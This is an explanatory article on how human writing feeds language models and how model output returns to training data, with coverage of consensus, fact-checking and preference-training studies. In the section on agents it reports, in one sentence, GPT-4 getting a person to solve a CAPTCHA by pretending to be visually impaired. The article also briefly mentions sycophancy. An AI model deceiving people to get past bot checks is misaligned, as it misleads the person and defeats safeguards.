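# Feedback Loops Between AI Systems Trained on Collective Human Data and the People Who Use Them

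## How human writing goes into a model and comes back to people

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer people. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Google's Gemini both run on such models. Most of the text behind them was written by people for other people, in web pages, forum posts, articles and manuals. More than a billion people ask these systems questions, act on the answers and repeat them, and some of what they write afterwards becomes training data for later models. This creates a feedback loop, in which models learn from people whom earlier models have influenced. Researchers disagree about where the loop leads, and much of the disagreement is about how text gets into a model and back out to people.

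### How a model is made

Developers start by collecting text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources: information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The public information includes forums and blogs, and OpenAI filters out material such as spam and hate speech. Developers get much of their public text from Common Crawl, an open archive that has scanned the web regularly since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that filtered text from this archive goes into the most widely used models. The resulting datasets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

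In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. OpenAI's example is the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its early guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large sets of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is near zero when the probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. OpenAI says this stage takes months.

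A model trained to predict text learns how often each continuation appears. If nine in ten comparable sentences continue with "right", the best predictor gives "right" a probability of about nine in ten. Training doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so true sentences have an advantage only to the extent that they are more common or fit better with the rest of the text.

OpenAI maintains that a model's weights hold patterns and no copies of the text. But a model can still repeat its training data, and the company removes duplicate passages to lower that risk. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call a model a coarse-graining, a simplified summary that keeps some features of something complex and discards others, as a price or a census category does. They point out that training for good average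 performance makes results better in common situations and worse in rare ones. Models therefore do worst on subjects that few people wrote about, often with no sign in the answer that anything is missing.

A model fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer questions until it goes through preference training. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes two kinds of human data used for this, demonstrations and preference comparisons. In a demonstration, a trainer writes the sort of answer the model should give. In a comparison, a person reads alternative answers and marks the better one. Developers commonly train a second model on those marks to predict how a person would score any new answer, and then adjust the first model towards high-scoring answers. The model's answers therefore reflect the raters' preferences as well as the pre-training text, which far more people wrote.

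Pre-training data also has an end date, so a system with live search looks on the web when a question calls for newer information. It places text from the pages it finds next to the question, and the model writes an answer from both without any change to its weights.

### One claim, followed round the loop

Suppose a gardener writes on a public forum that coffee grounds keep slugs off lettuce. A crawler copies the page, the post passes the developer's filters, and it becomes a few dozen of the trillions of tokens in the training data. The post alone barely changes the model's weights. But other gardeners have written much the same thing, and together their posts make the model likely to mention coffee grounds when asked about slugs.

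A second gardener then asks a chatbot what to do about slugs. The chatbot recommends coffee grounds in a fluent paragraph that leaves out the forum, the author and the one reply in the thread from someone who had tried the trick without success. The gardener includes the tip in a report for the local allotment society. The society posts the report on its website, and the next web crawl collects it.

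The next training set contains one more copy of the claim about coffee grounds and slugs. The copy looks like independent testimony from someone who grows lettuce, but nobody has tested the claim in the meantime. Because pre-training responds to frequency, the next model will give the claim a very slightly higher probability than it otherwise would. If the second gardener had tried the grounds, counted the slugs and written up the result, the same path would have carried new evidence. The loop transmits corrections as readily as errors, and the balance depends on how often people check something before they pass it on.

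In principle, someone could trace the tip back to the forum. Farrell and Shalizi note that researchers with access to both a model and its training text can connect an output to individual source texts and their authors, but the second gardener has access to neither.

### Three routes back into training

A lot of model output reaches the web with less human handling than the allotment report received, and this machine-written text is the easiest return route to measure. Visokay and colleagues ran AI detectors over 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected statistically for the detectors' false alarms and misses. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

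Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the least-linked sites, those of small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. The share was 11.6% among the few hundred most central domains and about 6% on American government and university domains.

Estimates of how much web text is written with AI vary. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages. Both teams used Common Crawl and had a detector in common, so the gap probably comes from what they counted. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged as written or substantially edited by AI, while Visokay and colleagues also adjusted for machine text that detectors miss. Among pages published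 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Pew's figure is over a third.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes a count by the firm Graphite in which mainly AI-generated pieces have made up around half of new English-language articles since early 2025. Even if that share stays level, the AI-generated share of all pages can rise, because older human-written pages make up less of the total each year.

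These percentages don't measure the share of machine text in a training set, because developers filter and weight what they crawl. A developer who favours well-linked sites will take in less machine text. Developers also deliberately add synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model, and OpenAI reports using more of it in some of its training. Researchers use experiments to test whether machine text damages later models, a problem they call model collapse.

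Users' ratings and conversations form a separate route into the model. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* lists, among its training sources, human feedback from trainers, employees and users whose data settings allow it. This route mostly carries judgements of answers. The second gardener can rate the slug advice as helpful the same evening, before finding out whether it works. Ratings never become public, so outside researchers cannot sample them as they sample web pages from Common Crawl.

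AI's influence on training data is hardest to see when it comes through people whose habits changed before they wrote anything. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), two complexity scientists, describe this in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. Developers can keep machine-written text out of a dataset by keeping pre-AI archives, filtering out synthetic content or paying for new human writing, but these measures all depend on there being people whose writing AI has not influenced. If models have already changed how people phrase things or which options occur to them, the text people write without AI carries that influence too, and no filter will catch it because a human did write the text.

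So far, the evidence for this route is mostly about vocabulary. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies that found words typical of AI output spreading in academic papers and in podcasts. Pew found that a set of such words, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from about 12 to 26 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026 on web pages published since ChatGPT's launch, with nearly all of the rise by early 2024. That rise could come from people changing how they write or from people pasting in AI output. Podcasts are better evidence that people have changed because they record speech, although some podcasters read from scripts.

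### How fast each route runs

New text on the web does not enter a model until the next pre-training run. Farrell and Shalizi observe that the most capable models cost so much to train that developers update them infrequently, whereas they can update the much cheaper models that match advertisements and social media posts to users far more quickly. In July 2026, Google had started pre-training Gemini 4 while Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing, according to its chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). New releases are more frequent than new pre-training runs because a release can rework an existing base model. Google plans monthly releases, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*.

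Ratings can affect a model sooner, since preference training starts from a finished base model and costs much less. In principle, a developer can collect ratings one month and train on them the next. Changes in people's habits have no fixed schedule. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno contrast print, which influenced public opinion over generations, with language models, whose influence they see unfolding over months or years. The changed writing can then affect a model only after a crawl collects it and a developer uses it in a training run.

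Some channels don't require retraining. A developer can change the system instructions, the hidden text placed ahead of every conversation, for all users in an afternoon. Search results change when the pages do. Stored memories, the notes a chatbot keeps about a user for later conversations, affect the next answer, but only for that user. The allotment report could turn up in a stranger's answer through live search within days of going online. This short loop is also easier to break. If the society deletes the page, the report soon drops out of search, whereas a pattern in the weights lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

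### How many people use these systems

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from 900 million in February, and over 100 million of them were paying. OpenAI gave these figures at a press briefing, which Bloomberg covered and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed. Gemini passed one billion monthly users in August, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* explains that Google counted use of the app across its ecosystem. Pichai says AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, also has a billion monthly users. These counts can't be added together, because the same people may use several of these products and ChatGPT's count is weekly while the others are monthly.

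Live search has also grown. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that OpenAI puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume, counting each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Southern adds that traffic data doesn't match this estimate. Pew finds that around half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily.

How much people use AI is a loose guide to how much it influences them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases in which a person adopts an AI recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking or comparison. They cannot say how common this is, because most existing studies record intentions, adoption or self-reports.

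### Three views of what the system is

Farrell and Shalizi are among those who see a model as shared memory, which people use to draw on what others have written, much as they use a library. Another view is that a model is a form of agreement, in which its answers are a working settlement among the many people who wrote the text and rated the replies, and users go along with it. The third view is that a model is an agent that shapes its users. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno hold a weak form of this view, calling models social actors because their outputs change what people do, but making no claim about consciousness.

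The three views imply different effects of the loop. A memory can decay if copies crowd out new contributions. An agreement can settle, perhaps to the point of lock-in, where new evidence no longer shifts a dominant belief. An agent would push its users in some direction, which someone would have to identify.

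## The view that a model is shared memory

On the memory view, someone who asks a chatbot about slugs is consulting the gardeners who have written about slugs. Farrell and Shalizi set out this view with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They describe large models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and think it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents.

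People who hold this view compare models with two groups of older inventions. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print, libraries and internet search, change how information passes from one person to another. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense what many people know or want into a simpler form, so that people who will never meet can coordinate. Steam and electricity also had cultural effects, but they belong to neither group.

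Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, compares language models to library card catalogues, which also brought readers into contact with other minds. Shalizi thinks worrying that language models will become uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

### Prices and other summaries

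Farrell and Shalizi apply the idea of a coarse-graining to models, but it is easiest to see in the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has in full. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle.

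Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. Demand for the substitutes rises, and the adjustment spreads to their own substitutes. The higher price shows everyone involved that tin is scarcer, which is all they need to know. Hardly any of them know why it became scarce, where that happened or who was involved.

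Hayek had less faith in the statistics that central planners use, because they lump together goods that differ in location, quality and other details. Those details may matter a great deal to someone deciding what to do on the spot.

Farrell and colleagues argue that a model summarizes written and pictured culture the way a price summarizes an economy. Both summaries are lossy, so nobody can recover the original from them. But people can work on the summary that a model provides. They can ask a model to put ornate prose into plain language, or a simple argument into flowery metaphors, and so use a body of text that was previously too large and disorderly to handle.

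The comparison with prices is weak in one respect, because nothing corrects a model's answer about slugs the way trading corrects a price. People with local knowledge move a price by continually buying and selling, and those who misjudge it lose money. A model is closer to the planner's statistics, since a developer compiles it at intervals from whatever people happened to write down.

Any summary can mislead people who forget what it omits. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables before the 2008 crisis. The economy looked stable by those measures while trouble built up in the housing market, which the banks paid little attention to.

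### The authors behind an answer

Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot to write a cover letter is in a relationship with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. The user sees only the machine that stands between them and these people. In another example, from Shalizi, a programmer asks for a search pattern to clean up some data, and the model connects the programmer with the people who used to post on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

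If *x* is a prompt and *y* a possible continuation, the model's output is a sample from its estimate of P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each continuation given that prompt. Most prompts have never occurred before in exactly those words, so the model has to base its estimate on contexts that look similar, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing allows the model to answer new questions sensibly. It also determines which differences between contexts the model ignores, which Shalizi identifies as part of the reason models are lossy.

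Shalizi also borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with that person, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in signs, conventions and methods. The alphabet, for example, took much intelligence to invent but takes very little to learn. Because models have absorbed nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture, Shalizi expects them to offer people intellect but no creative intelligence.

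Shalizi argues in a footnote that if the people who rate answers use chatbots themselves, the result is a chain of mediation but not a loop. That is right for a single answer. But there is a loop once a developer trains the next model on the cover letter or the rating, because the applicant then becomes one of the earlier authors whom the next applicant consults.

### Imitation and innovation

Someone has to find things out before a memory can hold them. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes imitation, which passes on existing knowledge or skill, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. The gardener who repeated the coffee-grounds tip was imitating, but would have been innovating in a small way by trying the grounds and counting the slugs.

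Imitation can involve some generalising. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. But faithful copying can conflict with finding the truth. Children who watch an adult perform a complicated action often copy every step, including those that don't affect the result. This helps both skills and pointless steps survive from one generation to the next.

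Yiu and colleagues tested the distinction with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but wouldn't help; a round-bottomed teapot, which could be traced around; and a stove. In the imitation task, participants had to pick the object that went best with a compass, which was the ruler. In the innovation task, they had to pick something to draw the circle with, and the correct choice was the teapot. The researchers gave the same kinds of problem to 42 children, 30 adults and five language models. They gave the models each problem six times, with the options in different orders.

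| Who answered | Imitation task | Innovation task |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choices would score about 33%, so text-davinci-003, the oldest of the OpenAI models, was favoring the wrong object. The memory view predicts this, because compasses appear in text with rulers far more often than with teapots. But GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children, a gap of less than two standard errors, and far ahead of its predecessor. The results show a weakness of early models more clearly than a permanent limit, and AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had long been open.

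Another set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Some versions need a single block and others need a combination. The machine and the word "blicket" are invented, so earlier knowledge is little help. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, and made the machine go. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's trials in words to several models, which failed to infer the rule. Unlike the children, the models could not choose their own experiments. Some models also cited the team's earlier articles on blicket detectors as the source of their answers, which shows that it is hard to keep a test new to models after it has been published.

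The part of the argument more likely to hold up is that learning to predict text involves no check against the world. Yiu and colleagues accept that other kinds of AI come closer to seeking the truth, including systems that act on the world and use the results to revise a model of it, although the ones they tested were still very limited.

### What the view predicts for the loop

If models are lossy summaries of what people write, their errors should be concentrated in rare cases. For example, a model might be trained on a thousand posts about when to sow lettuce outdoors, 950 from mild lowland gardens where March is right and 50 from cold uplands where May is right. If the model ignores the difference between regions, it gives "March" a probability of 95%, so most users get good advice but nearly every upland gardener is told the wrong month.

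Suppose the next thousand posts come from the same mix of places, but half of the upland gardeners repeat what a chatbot told them. Then only 25 posts recommend May, and its probability falls from 5% to 2.5%. Posts from upland gardeners who lost their seedlings would counteract this drop. A model that distinguished between the two climates would too, but it would need enough upland posts to learn from.

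Farrell and Shalizi see the same problem in public administration. An official who meets an odd case can use it to refine a rule, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner on public consultations, where models are good at grouping thousands of comments into broad themes but bad at picking out the one that raises a problem nobody had thought of, which may be the most useful comment.

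The view also predicts that summaries will change the things they summarise. This idea comes from the anthropologist James Scott, who studied how states make societies "legible", or easy for officials to read. *Book Review* (2017), a review of Scott's *Seeing Like a State* on the blog Slate Star Codex, retells the book's opening example. In eighteenth-century Prussia, reformers who wanted more timber replaced mixed forests with grids of identical Norway spruces. A simple count of trees could then describe the forest quite well, because the planters had removed most of what a count leaves out.

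In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott contrasts local names, which are precise enough for people who know the area, with official names, which have to guide strangers through many places. Jacob Levy, also writing in Cato Unbound (2010), points out that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping society until they can know it, and that they often succeed well enough for their own purposes.

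By the same argument, people may adapt to what language models capture. Policymakers may focus on what a model's summary shows, and writers may adopt forms that a model handles well. The next model would then be more accurate because its subject had become simpler. So high accuracy on new text can't show that a model has preserved the variety of what people know.

Farrell and colleagues leave open whether the overall result will be more or less sameness, a question researchers now have measurements on. They contrast the sociologist Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform with John Stuart Mill's hope that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. They also suggest that developers could deliberately preserve variety, for instance by building several models with different perspectives and having them debate.

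### Who gains from the memory

Farrell and colleagues argue that every cultural technology creates conflict between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers, for example, need each other, but each gains when the other's share is small. Digital copying had already intensified this conflict, as the troubles of local newspapers and academic journals show. Large models could intensify it further because they process so much information at once and because a few companies own them.

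Summaries can also favour one side in ways that are hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's work on the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Elevator owners, who bought and stored the grain, learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poorer batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but had trouble organising against a grading system that looked purely technical.

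People who write training text are in some ways worse off than the farmers, who at least sold their grain. Someone whose forum post improves a model usually gets neither payment nor new visitors to the forum. If contributors stop posting as a result, the memory loses its supply of new material, so whether contributions to public sites fall is an important test of the argument.

The view does not imply that this outcome is inevitable. Farrell and colleagues point to the institutions that grew up around earlier technologies, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Insiders and outsiders had to fight for these institutions, which needed constant revision.

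### H. G. Wells's World Brain

The English novelist H. G. Wells proposed a shared memory of this kind in *World Brain* (1938), a collection of lectures and essays. He described a permanent world encyclopaedia that would become a "complete planetary memory for all mankind". Universities and research institutions everywhere would send it their findings. A standing staff of editors would sort, summarise and compare the material, then return it to the public through schools, books and the press. Wells expected microfilm to let a student anywhere examine an exact copy of any document, and he wanted duplicates of the whole collection kept in several parts of the world in case one was destroyed.

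Wells anticipated some of today's arguments. To people who feared that everybody would end up thinking alike, he answered that life is no richer when every clock in a town keeps its own time. That answer works well for clocks and sea charts, where people need a common standard, but less well for opinions and literary styles. He also recognised that an encyclopaedia that had gathered most of the original sources would be "in effect a world monopoly", and saw this mainly as a way to pay for it. He worried that publishers would exploit the project or tie up the copyrights first.

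### A library keeps its books intact

Wells wanted selections and quotations from the best existing accounts, because he saw no reason to paraphrase what someone had already put well. He also wanted complete references to primary sources. A language model paraphrases almost everything, often without attribution, and can produce statements that no author made. Critics can fairly object that a memory that alters its contents and loses their sources is not much like a library.

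Defenders reply that models were compared with prices as well as libraries from the start, and that a price also transforms the information that goes into it and drops the names of the people who supplied it. They add that influence functions, which Shalizi names as the method for tracing an output to its sources, can also estimate how much each training text contributed. *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (Vasilaki, 2025) instead gives up the idea of storage and describes models as collective human knowledge, "many voices, made promptable", which a user draws out in conversation.

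These replies justify calling a model a social technology, but they don't remove the practical difficulty. A tin buyer can act on the price without knowing who caused the shortage, but a gardener deciding whether to trust a model's tip needs to know whether ten people tried it or one person tried it and nine repeated it. Influence functions could show which posts shaped the answer, but not whether their authors had checked anything. Chatbots with live search can link to pages, which restores some of the references Wells wanted.

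### Systems that carry out tasks

The comparison to a card catalogue doesn't cover models that carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or repairing a program. Developers now run models as agents, in software that lets them plan steps, use tools and continue until a task is finished. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives the example of GPT-4 getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to be visually impaired. Schneider starts from Wells's World Brain and reaches a very different conclusion from Shalizi's. Schneider argues that as AI services connect with one another and with their users, they will form planetary networks that develop goals of their own, with people as nodes that both send and receive signals.

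Shalizi answers that telling a model to be an agent only changes the prompt. On this view, the model then produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, and it has no goals even in the way a thermostat has one. This describes a model fresh from pre-training well, but it fits less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests. Shalizi acknowledges that training on human feedback deliberately moves a model away from the distribution of its original text. A system that runs a program, reads the error message and keeps revising until the tests pass is comparing the current state with a target and acting to close the gap, which is at least what a thermostat does.

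Farrell offers a different defence in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025). Markets and bureaucracies act on the world at enormous scale and tend to expand, yet nobody needs to suppose they have minds or plans. A tax office, for example, completes thousands of tasks a day without being a person. By this reasoning, a model that carries out tasks has become more like an office than a library, but it is still a social technology.

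This keeps the broader category but weakens the idea of memory. An office has aims that somebody gave it, so one has to ask who sets a model's aims and whether its behaviour stays within them. Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems could perceive the world, test their beliefs and form new goals. In 2025, however, they judged existing systems to be very far from human abilities of this kind and denied that larger language models would change that. Their prediction that the loop depends on people for new knowledge rests on that judgement. When a system runs an experiment and someone publishes the result, the next training set contains evidence that was not in the earlier human record.

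## The view that a model is a form of agreement

A library offers a reader several books that contradict each other, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. On the agreement view, that answer is a settlement, which raises the question of who agreed to it.

People can agree in several senses. The claim that coffee grounds keep slugs off lettuce could be the most common answer in the training data. It could be the expert consensus, accepted by most people who study slugs. It could be the outcome of a fair procedure, in which gardeners heard each other's reasons and voted under rules they all accepted. The gardeners whose posts are in the training data could also have consented to the use of their writing. An answer can involve any one of these kinds of agreement without the others. A gardening myth can be common without any expert support, and a model could match the experts exactly even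 if its developer never asked any author for permission.

### The commonest answer

Pre-training only pushes a model toward the most common answer, as measured by the amount of text rather than the number of people. Someone who posts every day has more influence than someone who posts once, and the many gardeners who never post have none. The model's answer also depends on how the question is framed. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) notes in *Consensus machines* that a model asked for evidence against a hypothesis tends to answer differently from one asked about the hypothesis directly.

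The value of a common answer depends on whether people reached it separately. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of independent judges can be much more reliable than any one of them. If eleven gardeners are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous. Likewise, when the allotment report repeated a chatbot's slug tip, the tip became more common but no better supported.

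### The case for consensus machines

Hausfather calls language models "consensus machines". The consensus is whatever training has made most probable, which Hausfather accepts is not a vote of experts but argues is usually the mainstream expert answer. Claims that appear often and consistently in the training text start with an advantage. Preference training then narrows many plausible replies to one that people find good. Live search adds material from journals, newspapers and official reports. Hausfather noticed that even Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, keeps giving scientifically accurate answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution to users who hoped for something else.

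The first of these steps is the weakest, because experts may not write more than confident amateurs. On subjects where amateurs write more, the argument depends on developers' filters, the raters' judgement and the quality of the search results.

The journalist Dylan Matthews makes the case on a larger scale in *Pro-social media*, which divides media into converging and diverging kinds. Printing was a diverging medium in sixteenth-century Europe because it spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts that contradicted each other. American network television was a converging medium, with 90% of the sets in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s tuned to one of three newscasts. Matthews thinks social media made people's views of reality diverge and that language models will make them converge again, since a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. After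 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which many of the conservatives in the thread did not want to hear, and Matthews reports that other companies' models gave similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026). Matthews quotes Williams's summary: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams argues that companies build chatbots to be accurate and useful, while social media companies choose posts that hold attention. A chatbot also stays polite and can respond to one person's particular reasons for doubt, which no broadcaster can do. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and bases it largely on personal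 use of the models.

Both writers see risks. Experts are sometimes wrong, and a public with fewer sources of dissent would take longer to find out. Matthews recalls that CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for editorialising in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation, so the shared reality of the network era was also slanted. Matthews's biggest concern about the prediction is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy, because a sycophantic model would give different users different answers. *AI ↔ Social Media? (2026)*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, mentions an article that found some support for the contrast in American election-survey data, but also points to reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots reinforce delusions.

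### When people ask Grok to settle an argument

The argument can be tested on X, where users tag Grok or the AI search engine Perplexity under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

If models converge on one view of reality, the Grok and Perplexity bots should usually agree. On posts that both had rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other false, and the rest were milder differences. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

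*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites different figures for the same study. It gives 1.56 million requests and, on 188 posts, 57.9% agreement between Grok and a fact-checker, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. By these figures, Grok agrees with a professional about as often as another professional does. But the professionals disagreed with each other on about two posts in five, so this is a lower standard than "expert consensus" suggests.

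Wack and Warren also sampled requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and used Perplexity's search model to check some of the verdicts. Among the claims it could resolve, its results matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones. This looks like much more agreement than Renault and colleagues found, but the check covered only sincere requests and excluded unresolved claims. Grok named or linked a source in only 30.4% of its answers and referred vaguely to reports or searches in another 59.8%. Most users therefore had no way to tell whether Grok was relaying what experts said or just the most common claim it had found.

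Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both bots nevertheless rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines. Matthews's prediction requires both the bots' answers and people's trust in them to converge, and the answers may be converging faster.

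X has another way of reaching agreement, called Community Notes. Volunteers write corrections, and the site displays those that raters from different camps find helpful. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about. There were about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. However, *Asking Grok (2026)*, by Bobek and colleagues, found that Grok's answers often reach small audiences.

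Speed helps Grok here, but it is a weakness when nobody has yet established the facts. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims shortly before publishing its findings on them. Some of the models wrongly said that pictures and footage were from Iran or Israel, and Full Fact concluded that people can't rely on chatbots to check claims during breaking news.

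### Where economists disagree

A model that reports expert opinion faithfully should do well where experts agree and show doubt where they don't. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested this with the Clark Center's panels of leading academic economists, who have voted on propositions about trade, taxes, finance and other subjects since 2011. The study covers 885 propositions and 45,983 individual responses. The researchers asked 15 models to answer as expert economists on the same five-point scale, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and to give a short reason and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

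A model scored a match when it chose the panel's most common vote. Gemini 3.0 Flash matched most often, at 64.6%, and Grok 4.1 least often, at 45.2%. Individual economists matched the most common vote 52.4% of the time, so all but two of the models predicted the panel better than a typical member did. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the most common vote on 96.6% of the propositions.

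The models did worse on propositions from after 2019. But when Gürdal and Torul controlled for how far the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain, the time trend shrank by 74% and was no longer statistically significant. Recent questions were harder for the models mainly because experts were more divided on them.

The scoring produces part of this result. If 40% of economists agree with a proposition, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree, "Agree" counts as the correct answer even though most of the panel chose something else. Economists also miss the most common answer more often on such questions. The models' confidence is therefore better evidence than their scores. Models answered "Uncertain" 12.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the economists, and their average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became clearly less confident as the experts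 became more divided, while Grok 4.1's confidence hardly changed. On the most disputed groups of questions, mostly in finance and macroeconomics, models matched the panel less than 40% of the time and still reported high confidence.

Across all the questions, the confidence scores of 13 of the 15 models matched their accuracy more closely than the economists' did, because most of the questions are settled. The results also come from a single prompt, without extended reasoning for most models, and from models released by early 2026. These results support a limited version of the consensus-machine argument. Models reproduce settled expert opinion well, but on disputed questions their answers tend to favor one side, with more confidence than the experts have.

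The models' answers also reflected some experts' views more than others. Answers from 13 of the 15 models were closer to the views of market-oriented economists than to those of economists who favour intervention. Answers from 13 models also leaned towards the views of Nobel laureates, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points.

### How preference training adds up raters

Preference training has to turn the opinions of many raters into one score for each answer, which makes it a kind of election. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when a developer pools comparisons from raters who want different things, the scoring model ranks answers as an election by Borda count would.

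In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose a gardener asks how to deal with slugs, and the possible answers are to scatter slug pellets (A), put up barriers (B) or do nothing (C). Of 100 raters, 55 rank them A, B, C. The other 45 object to pellets and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
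|---|---|---|---|
| A, pellets | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B, barriers | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C, nothing | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Pellets beat barriers by 55 votes to 45 and beat doing nothing by the same margin. Pellets would win a series of pairwise votes, but barriers win the Borda count.

Preference training gets the same result without anyone counting points. The scoring model gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*), and it assumes that the probability of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is

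P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so an answer with more total wins gets a higher score. Here barriers get 45% of the votes against pellets and 100% against doing nothing, for a total of 1.45, while pellets get 55% against each alternative, for 1.10. These are the Borda totals divided by 100. The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters prefer barriers to pellets, although only 45% do.

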